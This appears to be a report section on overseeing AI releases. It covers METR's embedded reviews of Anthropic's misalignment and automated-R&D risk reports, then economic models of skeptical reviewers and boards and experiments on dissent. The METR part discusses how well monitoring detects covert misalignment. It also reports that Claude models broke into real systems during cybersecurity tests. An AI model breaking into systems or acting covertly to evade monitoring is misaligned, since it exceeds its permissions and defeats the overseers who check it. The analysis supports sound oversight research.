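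### Who selects, pays and admits AI evaluators

A red team tests a system or plan by trying to make it fail. Red teams and outside evaluators of AI usually have no veto. Like Gujarat's auditors, they supply evidence that somebody else uses to decide. An in-house team, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, depends on the company for both its salaries and its access to the systems it tests. Outside evaluators can avoid depending on the company for pay more easily than they can for access.

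Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls in them.

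Anthropic compares the arrangement to government examiners who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Gyges also points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. He adds that METR's staff of about 35 cannot keep track of a company with thousands of employees. The objection about access seems the strongest, because an evaluator that expects to be shut out has a reason to soften its conclusions, like the regulator in Leaver's model.

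Working with several companies may reduce that pressure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator with access to four companies loses less if one of them ends the relationship, though it would still lose access to that company.

Outside review can also help whatever the reviewers believe. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering material to share with METR later found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. They found it because they had to prepare evidence for an outsider, and it did not matter whether that outsider was a skeptic or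 an enthusiast.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public test of this kind of oversight concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company put the risk of catastrophic harm at low, up from very low in February.

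METR published its review of that part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mostly for a different reason. They relied much more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. That makes their agreement less reassuring about future models, since capabilities are growing quickly.

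METR criticized the rest of the argument and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR had also read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers could learn of this conclusion but could not check the examples.

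The terms of the review made capture a real risk. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. It did neither, and they say they changed none of their conclusions after receiving the company's comments. An unused veto can still make reviewers cautious, but the criticism they published makes much self-censorship unlikely.

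METR gained better access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the existence of redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

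An outsider's access to private documents matters because a company's public report can be more certain than its private one. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a disclosed passage from the private version was less certain: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

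| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who controls what the reviewer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The auditor, who risks losing the client |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | The auditor, subject to repeat measurements |
| METR's October 20 review | Anthropic engages METR | METR takes no cash from AI companies | Anthropic could redact the review or stop publication |
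| METR's November 5 assessment | Anthropic engages METR | METR takes no cash from AI companies | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |

METR's reviews of Anthropic have become more critical, if anything. They should have become gentler if working with the company were steadily capturing METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but recorded some disagreements. The review of the February 2026 report found part of the company's case inadequate, and the October review found larger gaps. However, Anthropic's models also became more capable over that year, so reviewers could have found more to criticize even if their standards were slipping.

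METR's reports show that people who work closely with a company can criticize it in public, but not what a skeptic with a veto would have done with the same evidence. A moderate might approve a model because METR's best guess was that the risk was low, while a skeptic might refuse because METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so other scientists can judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly. Heavy redactions weaken that safeguard. The Gujarat approach would instead change who chooses and pays the evaluator. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence. Public funding would resemble Gujarat's central pool, but Anthropic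 would keep an important part of its influence if it could still choose the evaluators.

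## What a skeptical overseer finds out, and what project teams disclose

In the examples so far, every overseer saw the same red, amber and green marks. In practice, an overseer has to get the evidence by investigating or by asking the project team, and the overseer's views affect both. A skeptic may look harder than someone who likes the project, but the team may tell a skeptic less. Economists and political scientists have modeled both effects, mostly for government officials and company boards.

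### Why a hostile reviewer may work harder

Careful reviewing is tedious, and leaders can rarely tell how closely someone read a file. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) asked who would review carefully anyway, and concluded that officials should often be biased, with some favoring the people whose cases they decide and others hostile to them.

Whether a sympathetic or a hostile official works better depends on whether the people affected want an accurate decision. In an earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), Prendergast contrasts heart patients with tax cheats. Patients want surgery only if they need it, so a doctor who cares about them will diagnose them carefully. Tax cheats hope for a careless inspector, and an inspector who sympathized with them would have little reason to be thorough.

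A project team can be in the tax cheat's position without being dishonest. Suppose half of a company's projects are sound and half are harmful, and a team gains 10 units if its project is approved, whether the project is sound or harmful. A careful reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent. Each approves half of all projects, so the team gains 5 units on average with either reviewer.

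Now suppose teams can complain to a higher body, which reverses half of the wrongful refusals, while nobody complains about wrongful approvals. With the careful reviewer, 95 percent of sound projects and 10 percent of harmful ones go ahead, and the team's average gain is 5.25 units. With the careless reviewer, 80 percent of sound projects and 40 percent of harmful ones go ahead, and the average gain is 6. The team does better with the careless reviewer because wrongful approvals stand while half of the wrongful refusals are reversed. A reviewer who wants the team to gain less therefore has a reason to be careful.

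If harmful projects are worth more to the team than sound ones, perhaps because skipping safety work means an earlier release, the team prefers a careless reviewer even when it can't complain. But if a failure would ruin the team, its members want someone who will catch the problem, and a friendly reviewer works harder. The case for a hostile reviewer is therefore strongest when outsiders would bear most of the harm.

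Prendergast's evidence consists of surveys in which social workers say they want to help their clients and studies that describe police officers as suspicious of the public. This evidence fits the theory but doesn't show that suspicious officers investigate better.

Another assumption of the model is that leaders can see what the reviewer found, so a reviewer cannot recommend a refusal that the evidence does not support. A final veto doesn't guarantee this, because a hostile reviewer who doesn't have to give reasons can refuse a project without reading its file and stop the team from gaining anything.

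### Looking for evidence to change someone's mind

An overseer who isn't hostile to the team may still work hard because they think the leaders are wrong and want to prove it. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models this motive. A decision maker chooses a number *a*, and both the decision maker and an adviser want it to match the true state of the world, *w*. Each receives a payoff of −(*a* − *w*)², so missing by 2 is four times as bad as missing by 1. The two start with different expectations about *w*, and each knows what the other expects. The adviser decides how much effort to spend looking for evidence.

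Let *w* be the number of months of testing a new AI model needs beyond what the company has planned. The chief executive expects *w* to be 0 and a skeptical adviser expects it to be 2, each with a variance of 1. A study would estimate *w* with an error variance of 1. Because the study would be as reliable as the executive's own estimate, the executive would move halfway from 0 to its result. The skeptic expects that result to be 2, and so expects the study to move the decision from 0 extra months to 1. An adviser who shares the executive's estimate expects no movement on average.

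The adviser's expected loss is the remaining uncertainty about *w* plus the square of the gap between the decision and the one the adviser would make. For the skeptic, the loss is 1 + 2² = 5 without the study and 0.5 + 1² = 1.5 with it.

| Adviser | Expected loss without the study | Expected loss with the study | Gain from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 0, like the executive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
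| Expects 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Expects 0, but wants 2 months more than the model needs | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expects 2, and makes the decision | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The study is worth seven times as much to the skeptic as to the like-minded adviser. Suppose an adviser needs 2.5*p*² units of effort to have a chance *p* of finding usable evidence. The skeptic would work until the chance reached 70 percent, while the like-minded adviser would stop at 10 percent. Even an executive who is sure the skeptic is wrong benefits from the extra effort, because better evidence improves the decision whether it supports the project or not.

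So far, the executive has seen the study's result. If only the skeptic sees it, the skeptic may hide it. If the executive thinks there is an even chance that the skeptic has a result, the skeptic will hide any result between about −4.4 and −0.4, because it would persuade the executive to cut the planned testing. A result below −4.4 would convince even the skeptic that the planned testing was far too long, so the skeptic would reveal it. Because the executive knows this, they take silence as a hint that the model needs less testing and cut about a fifth of a month from the plan.

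That suspicion gives the skeptic another reason to find evidence worth showing, but the executive still doesn't see whatever the skeptic hides. Che and Kartik proved that a slight difference of opinion is always better than none, because an adviser who disagrees only slightly hides very little. A large difference may or may not be worthwhile. If leaders tend to ignore evidence that is far from their own views, or take it as a sign of incompetence, an extreme skeptic may expect to fail and stop trying.

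Under the approval rule earlier in the report, an overseer who expects more harm behaves the same as one who weighs harm more heavily, but here the two behave differently. The adviser in the third row of the table agrees with the executive about the facts but wants two extra months as insurance. On average, this adviser doesn't expect a study to bring the executive closer to the adviser's position, so a study is worth only 0.5 units to this adviser, the same as to the like-minded one. If the adviser can also hide results, a small difference in values may do more harm than good. In a numerical example from Che and Kartik, the decision maker did worse with an adviser whose values differed slightly, and could do better only when they differed a lot.

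The best adviser in this model may be someone who expects trouble but is keen on the product. Suppose the skeptic expects the AI model to need 2 extra months but would accept 1 month less than it needs. Once a reading arrives, the skeptic and the executive want the same decision, so the skeptic has no reason to hide anything. The study is still worth 1.5 units to this adviser, three times as much as to the like-minded one.

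These results apply to decisions that are a matter of degree. Che and Kartik note that in models with a yes-or-no decision, an adviser with opposed values can be the better choice. If the leaders would otherwise approve a release that the adviser dislikes, new evidence might change their minds and at worst will change nothing. An overseer who weighs harm heavily may therefore have good reason to investigate a release, as long as someone else makes the final decision.

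### What changes when the skeptic decides

In the last row of the table, the executive hands the decision to the skeptic, who can now order two extra months without a study. Evidence would only refine that choice, so it is worth 0.5 units instead of 3.5, and the chance of finding any falls from 70 to 10 percent. Che and Kartik call this complacency. By the executive's own estimates, the expected loss rises from 0.65 units to 4.65, because there is less evidence and the skeptic chooses too much testing.

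Che and Kartik found that when a decision maker and an adviser both see all the evidence and differ only in their expectations, the decision maker does better to keep the decision, however large the difference. When evidence is private, they found that the decision maker does best to keep the decision and choose an adviser who disagrees a little.

A veto gives its holder less power than this, because the holder can stop a release but cannot design one. But a skeptic who would refuse any release not proven safe can use a veto without persuading anyone, and so has less reason to investigate. The model therefore supports giving skeptics a voice more clearly than it supports giving them a veto. Skeptics should keep more of their motive to investigate if a higher body can override the veto, or if the veto only delays a release and expires unless they make a convincing case.

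A veto also gives the team more reason to find evidence, because it has to persuade the skeptic. In Che and Kartik's model, too, the person who gives up the decision works harder to find evidence. If the team can test its own system more easily than an overseer can, the team and overseer together may produce more evidence.

Che and Kartik offer little evidence from real organizations. They report that US Supreme Court majority opinions tend to be longer when more justices dissent, as one would expect if opposition makes people argue more thoroughly. But difficult cases could produce both more dissent and longer opinions.

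### What executives tell a tough board

A team that has to persuade a skeptic will show the evidence that helps its case but may withhold the rest. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, 2007) is about a chief executive who could use the board's advice. The board can advise better if the executive shares information with it, but it will also use that information to monitor the executive more closely. Because independent directors monitor more strictly, the executive may tell them less, and shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

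In an earlier version, *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2003), the executive worries about dismissal. Suppose the board's advice is worth 2 units to the executive and keeping the job is worth 20. If the executive shares what they know and the board then investigates, the chance of dismissal rises by 40 percentage points. Sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of an investigation is at most 25 percent, since 0.25 × 0.4 × 20 = 2. The executive would tell the board everything if it investigated 20 percent of the time and nothing if it investigated 30 percent of the time, so a board might learn more by promising to investigate less.

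Adams and Ferreira found some support for their model in data on 358 large American companies in 1998. They compared how closely boards monitored executives with what the executives stood to gain or lose, but acknowledged that it would be difficult to test how much executives tell their boards. Boards do sometimes complain about a lack of candor, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023.

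*Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) combines the two effects in one model, where a board can investigate for itself or ask the chief executive. Suppose the right size for a project is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the executive has private information that is right 90 percent of the time. The best estimate of the right size is then 0.1 after bad news and 0.9 after good news. The executive wants every project to be 0.5 larger than the best estimate.

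An unbiased board would choose a project size of 0.1 if the executive reported bad news and 0.9 if the executive reported good news. An executive with bad news wants 0.6, which is closer to 0.9, so the executive always reports good news and the board learns to ignore the reports. A slightly friendly board, which likes projects to be 0.1 larger, would choose 0.2 or 1.0. Both are equally far from 0.6, so the executive no longer gains by lying.

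The board that hears nothing useful has more reason to investigate. With these figures and the same pay, it would put in nearly three times as much effort as the friendly board. *Biased Boards*, a later summary by the same researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that a friendly board is better if the executive is well informed, and an aggressive one is better if the executive knows little that the board could learn by asking. So a friendly board doesn't prove that executives have captured it, since shareholders may have wanted a board that executives would talk to.

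An AI project team knows which tests it skipped, and may admit this to a friendly overseer. But the team may not know whether its model would try to escape human control, so an overseer who wants to find out has to test the model.

Baldenius and colleagues found that a board can also encourage honesty by promising its decisions in advance. In the example, an unbiased board could promise a project of size 0.2 after bad news and 1.0 after good news, the same sizes the friendly board would choose. With these promises, honest communication is possible when the board and the executive differ by up to 0.8, compared with 0.4 without them.

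A team that expects a refusal after bad news has a reason to hide it. The team might be more honest if the skeptic had promised in advance to approve a limited release when a test found certain problems. A skeptic with a veto would find it harder to make this kind of promise, because a refusal leaves no room for compromise.

### When the team chooses the tests

The executives in these models already have their information and decide only whether to share it. Gregor and Michaeli (2025), in *Board bias, information, and investment efficiency*, let the chief executive influence what information the company collects. They found that executives prepare a more informative report for a less friendly board, according to Board Agenda, and that such a board approves fewer but more profitable projects.

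The 100 invented projects, of which 10 are harmful, show why this can happen. Suppose teams can design any test they like but must report the result, and they want as many approvals as possible. The moderate accepts a risk of up to 20 percent and would approve every project untested, so the teams run no useful test and all 10 harmful projects go ahead. The skeptic's limit is 5 percent, so the teams need a test that catches at least 6 of the 10. The opponent's limit is 1 percent, so the test has to catch all 10.

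The opponent, who blocked everything in the earlier example, now approves 90 projects, none of them harmful, but only because a perfect test is available. If the best test could catch only 8 of the 10 harmful projects, the opponent would still refuse everything, and the teams would have no reason to run the test. A value-opposed overseer gives teams no reason to run even a perfect test.

### Work that the overseer cannot see

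Teams also have to decide how to spend their time. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, studied overseers whose only power over a proposal is to veto it, such as American courts that review new regulations. Both sides in their model want a better proposal, but the agency also has to put in the effort of writing it. The overseer can see some of that effort, such as formal studies and written replies to objections, and has to guess at the rest.

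Suppose a team can spend time on documented tests, which the overseer sees, and on informal debugging, which the overseer doesn't. Quality is 4 × (√*v* + √*h*), where *v* and *h* are the weeks of visible and hidden work. The cost to the team is half the square of the total weeks. Left alone, the team would spend 1 week on each, for a quality of 8 and a cost of 2.

Suppose a skeptic will approve the project only if its quality is at least 9.7. Spending 2 weeks on each kind of work would produce a quality of 11.3, but the skeptic cannot rely on the team to do that. After 2 weeks of visible work, the team would spend only about 0.6 weeks on debugging, and quality would be about 8.8. The skeptic therefore insists on much more visible work. The team spends about 3.75 weeks on documented tests and 0.25 weeks on debugging, for a quality of just over 9.7.

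The veto has improved the project, but the team took 4 weeks to achieve what it could have achieved in 3 by dividing its time well. The team also does less debugging than it would have done without an overseer. If debugging finds the most dangerous faults, a simple measure of quality could fail to detect a serious loss.

A stricter overseer can lose good projects. Suppose the skeptic requires a quality of 11, and the team gets nothing if it doesn't propose the project. Meeting the standard through visible work alone would take more effort than the project is worth to the team, so the team gives up. Yet 2 weeks on each kind of work would have satisfied the skeptic and left the team better off than giving up.

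Whether society should want a skeptic in this role depends partly on why teams do too little work. If they are avoiding effort, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson found that the best overseer is more skeptical than society, up to the point where the team gives up. But if the agency wants to regulate more than society does, and its time has other valuable uses, the veto makes it work until its proposal is barely good enough for the overseer. Taking that work into account, society would have been better off without the proposal. In that case, society does at least as well by removing the overseer or banning the activity.

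Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson warn that their analysis fits less well when an agency mainly pursues goals the overseer finds objectionable, as with a value-opposed overseer.

### When overseers can see for themselves

Many of these problems shrink when overseers do not have to rely on what others choose to tell them. *Biased Boards* predicts less friendly boards where information is easier to acquire. An overseer with direct access to a company's models and test records can risk annoying the team, because the overseer loses less if the team stops talking. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic have some of this independence, although Anthropic controls their access.

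Mandatory disclosure would help with the silence that Adams and Ferreira describe, since an executive could no longer choose to withhold a test result. But it can only reveal information that exists. Where teams choose their own tests, they might respond by running fewer or by avoiding questions whose answers could stop the project. An overseer who can order or run tests avoids this problem.

Adams and Ferreira suggest another solution, modeled on European companies that separate the board that advises management from the one that supervises it. A project team could tell a friendly adviser about its doubts without informing the skeptic who holds the veto. The team could then speak candidly, but the skeptic would decide without knowing about the doubts.

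Requiring disclosure matters less for the hidden work in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, because teams would willingly show the overseer their debugging if they could. Showing it would let them meet the same standard with less effort, but the work may be too hard to prove, or the overseer may be unable to judge it. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore recommend easier ways to disclose and more expert overseers. In the example, if the skeptic could see all the work, the team would spend about a week and a half on each kind of work and still reach a quality of 9.7.

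If leaders automatically see everything a skeptic's investigation finds, the skeptic can no longer hide reassuring results, and Che and Kartik's argument for choosing someone who disagrees becomes stronger. Making the skeptic publish the evidence for each refusal would leave the veto in place but make unsupported refusals easier to spot. If a higher body can also override a refusal, the skeptic again has to find evidence that will persuade someone else.

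## Whether dissent improves decisions: experiments and official objectors

A skeptic can affect a decision without finding new evidence, because other people have to think about the objection. Psychologists have tested whether considering an objection improves people's thinking, and whether someone assigned to object has the same effect as someone who sincerely disagrees. The Catholic Church and Israeli military intelligence have employed official objectors, who could argue against a decision but not veto it.

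### Authentic dissenters and devil's advocates

In the late 1990s Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, began comparing devil's advocates with authentic dissenters. Nemeth describes two of the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". The researchers had picked a case in which people favored a low award, and every participant's first choice was below $150,000.

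The researchers had written all the messages in advance. Each participant learned that two of the other three people agreed with them. In some groups the third person agreed as well. In others the third person argued for a high award, and participants believed that this person either held that view or was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The arguments were identical in both cases, so only that belief differed.

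Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's messages, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favor of the low award they already preferred. Nemeth concludes that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right all along. That is an inference, since a one-sided list of thoughts isn't quite the same as greater confidence, but it suggests that a devil's advocate exercise could leave a project team more attached to its plan.

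The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if people knew what the advocate really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the dissenting arguments from a script. Some groups faced an authentic dissenter. Others faced a devil's advocate known to agree with the majority, one known to believe the assigned arguments, or one whose own opinion was unknown. Participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

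*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people who had faced an authentic dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of three kinds of devil's advocate. What the devil's advocate believed made no difference.

The sincere devil's advocate held the same belief as the authentic dissenter and used the same words, and everyone knew it. But the experimenter's request to play the role was enough to remove the benefit. An organization that makes objecting a job may have the same problem, because a project team can dismiss even a sincere skeptic as someone who is paid to object.

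Nemeth suggests that a role-player doesn't show the courage of someone with a real conviction, and that nobody can change the mind of a person who is acting. The second reason should matter less for an overseer with a veto, because the team needs their approval and might win it with evidence. But neither experiment gave the dissenter a veto, and a skeptic with a veto wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

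The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people made better decisions, because an injury award has no correct answer and a longer list of solutions may not contain a better one.

### When no one has all the facts

A German experiment used a problem with a right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to act as a committee hiring an airline pilot. There were four candidates, and C was the best. Each student saw only part of each candidate's record:

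| Candidate | Full record | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| C | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

All three students saw the same four strengths of candidate A, but each saw a different pair of A's weaknesses. The facts about candidate C that were split among the students were mostly strengths. In preliminary tests, 87 percent of people who saw the full records chose C, compared with 11 percent of those who saw partial records. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because a group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know.

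A decision to release an AI model could have the same structure. Three reviewers might all know the model's four main strengths, while each has found two faults that the others missed. Each reviewer would see twice as many strengths as faults, although the model has more faults than strengths.

The students studied their information, wrote down which candidate they preferred and then handed everything in. The researchers used these preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that the choice had to be unanimous. In some other groups, used for comparison, every member saw the full records.

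| Members' views before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| They had all seen the full records | 19 | 100% |

Dissent helped even when the dissenter was wrong. A student who argued for B against two supporters of A made the group more likely to discover that C was better than either. When the dissenter was right, the group did even better. If a dissenter were right a third of the time and these rates applied, a group would find the best option about 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a group without disagreement.

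Groups that disagreed had more thorough discussions. They talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, compared with 54 percent. They also returned to each fact about twice as often. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts. Its members stated their preferences, saw that they matched and stopped. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that the groups with dissent succeeded more often largely because they talked more about candidate C.

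The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is less certain than that of a correct one. It rests on 12 successes in 46 groups against 2 in 28, a difference that is only just statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), groups with built-in disagreement found the best candidate 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups without it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this may be because Stasser and Titus set two pairs against each other instead of using a lone dissenter, or because their method often failed to create the intended disagreement. The 62 percent figure is also uncertain, because the students who preferred C had picked the best candidate from misleading information, and some of them may have been unusually good judges.

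All the students wanted to hire the best pilot, so the experiment tested disagreement about facts. None of them resembled a value-opposed overseer, who would have objected to hiring any pilot.

The unanimity rule gave every student some power to hold out, but not a veto that could stop the hiring. Only five groups were still undecided after 45 minutes, when the experimenter asked for a final decision. Because every group worked under the same rule, the experiment shows the effect of disagreement but not of the power to hold out. That power did little for the 28 groups that agreed at the start, since 26 of them chose the wrong candidate.

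Dissenters may improve a discussion and still lose the argument. Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 percent of the time. The group may also reject a dissenter even as its thinking improves. *Socially rejected while cognitively successful* (Curşeu, Schruijer and Boroş, 2012) examines this tension.

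### What assigned critics can do

Assigned critics have a better record than Nemeth's two experiments suggest. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews by Schwenk (1990) and Katzenstein (1996) as evidence that devil's advocates improve group decisions. The reviews also cover dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer an alternative plan. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that the benefit might come from the structured way of working that these methods give a group, rather than from dissent.

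The reviews and Nemeth's results could both be right. A group with an assigned critic may do better than one with no critic, but worse than one with an authentic dissenter. An organization that cannot find anyone who really objects to a project might therefore still gain something by assigning a critic.

Results also depend on who is in the group. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994), 25 groups did a complicated planning task using either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer. The researchers had also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly how many aspects of a problem they take into account. Among people who scored low, groups with a devil's advocate made worse recommendations than the other groups, and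 their members participated less equally. The study had no authentic dissenter, so it compares only two kinds of assigned criticism.

Another approach is to invite everyone to criticize. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues gave 52 groups of five women at Berkeley 20 minutes to suggest ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. They encouraged some groups to debate and criticize each other's ideas, told others not to criticize, and gave the rest no special instructions. The groups encouraged to debate produced more ideas than those with no special instructions, but not significantly more than those told not to criticize. The experiment measured the number of ideas, not whether they would work, but it suggests that permission to criticize at least does no harm. Inviting everyone to criticize also avoids the problem of the devil's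 advocate, because people who speak up can say what they really think.

Even Nemeth, in the interview with Schlitz, praised one kind of assigned criticism. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, staff who have decided to buy a stock must then spend several days writing a detailed case against the purchase and answer questions about it. Nemeth called this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. The exercise takes far more work than a ten-minute turn as devil's advocate, and it makes people question their own decision. An AI project team could write a similar case against its own release before the overseer's review, though Nemeth offered no data on whether the method improves Finchwood's investments.

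### The Catholic Church's devil's advocate

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where it is the popular name for the Promoter of the Faith. The promoter traditionally argued against candidates for sainthood both at beatification, which allows limited public veneration, and at canonization, which makes the candidate a saint. Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, says that Pope Urban VIII appointed the first permanent promoter, Antonio Cerri, in January 1631, though accounts often date the office to 1587.

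The office grew out of a problem in medieval criminal law. In the early 13th century, Pope Innocent III allowed church judges to open cases themselves against people with a public reputation for wrongdoing. Critics objected that such a judge was also the accuser and would be biased toward a guilty verdict. Church courts responded by giving the job of accuser to a separate official, the *promotor fiscalis*. In 1344 a church council at Noyon complained that some promoters made disproportionate accusations and imposed expenses, and it made promoters swear to bring cases only with just cause.

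The Church later used the same division of roles to decide who should be a saint. A candidate's supporters made the case for sainthood and the Promoter of the Faith argued against it. Under the law of 1917, cardinals and other advisers then weighed the arguments, but only the pope could decide, so the promoter had no veto.

But the promoter could make the supporters answer difficult questions. According to Catholic Answers' *Devil's Advocate*, the promoter had to write down every possible argument against a candidate, however slight it seemed. Gray explains that under the 1917 law the promoter filed objections to three successive versions of the case, and the supporters' advocate replied to each. The promoter could also challenge the validity of the investigations behind the case.

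The promoter also had a right to take part. The encyclopedia entry *Advocatus Diaboli* notes that from 1631 no act in the process was valid unless the promoter or a deputy was present. Corporate advisers often have no such protection, so an executive who expects an objection can leave them out of the meeting.

Pope John Paul II changed the system in 1983. The Promoter of the Faith still exists but now concentrates on theological questions, and the law no longer explicitly requires the promoter to oppose a candidate. A different official, the promoter of justice, is supposed to check local investigations. The local bishop appoints this official, whereas under the old law the promoter in Rome appointed the local promoter. The new arrangement is more open to capture because the bishop also oversees the investigation.

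Gray describes reasons for the reform other than a wish for less criticism: widespread frustration with slow procedures, a desire to use modern historical methods, and a workload too large for one official. Gray nevertheless thinks the reform substantially weakened the contest between two sides, and argues that such a contest is still useful. Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day 'devil's advocate' in the process of canonization* (2024) describes the current promoter's function as the same as the old devil's advocate's, but Gray's detailed comparison of the two sets of rules suggests a bigger change.

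The Church can still listen to outside critics. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens was an authentic dissenter with no power over the outcome, and the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism led officials to examine the case more carefully, but gives no evidence that it did.

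### Why beatifications rose

The number of beatifications rose sharply around the time the Church weakened the promoter's role. In *Martyrs and Confessors*, McCleary and Barro (2022) counted martyrs, killed out of hatred for the faith, separately from confessors, who lived virtuous lives but were not martyred.

| Period | Confessors beatified per year | Martyrs beatified per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1977 | 0.7 | 5 |
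| John Paul II | 12 | 40 |
| Benedict XVI | 12 | 97 |
| Francis (to early 2022) | 10 | 165 |

The 1983 reform also cut the wait before a case could open from 50 years to 5, and the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one, so we can't conclude that the devil's advocate had been holding candidates back. If a candidate with one accepted miracle had a 50% chance of a second, the change in the miracle rule alone could double the number who qualified, even with the devil's advocate still in place.

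The timing doesn't fit neatly either. John Paul II became pope in 1978, five years before the reform, so the figures for his papacy cover both the old system and the new one. Beatifications of confessors had also already been rising. By McCleary and Barro's counts, they averaged about 1.6 a year between 1901 and 1978, nearly three times the 19th-century rate.

The increase in beatified martyrs has another explanation. About two-thirds of the martyrs beatified under the three popes in the table died in the Spanish Civil War, most of them in 1936. Pope Paul VI had barred the Church from considering their cases until 50 years after their deaths, which worked like a delaying veto. The first were beatified in 1987, and popes have since beatified more than 2,000.

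The popes may also have wanted more saints. Barro and McCleary (2011), in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, found that since about 1900 the Church seems to have chosen saints partly in response to competition from Protestant and evangelical churches. A pope who wanted more saints would have had reason both to approve more candidates and to weaken the promoter, the official who argued against them. The weaker promoter could then be partly a result of the pope's goal rather than the main cause of the increase.

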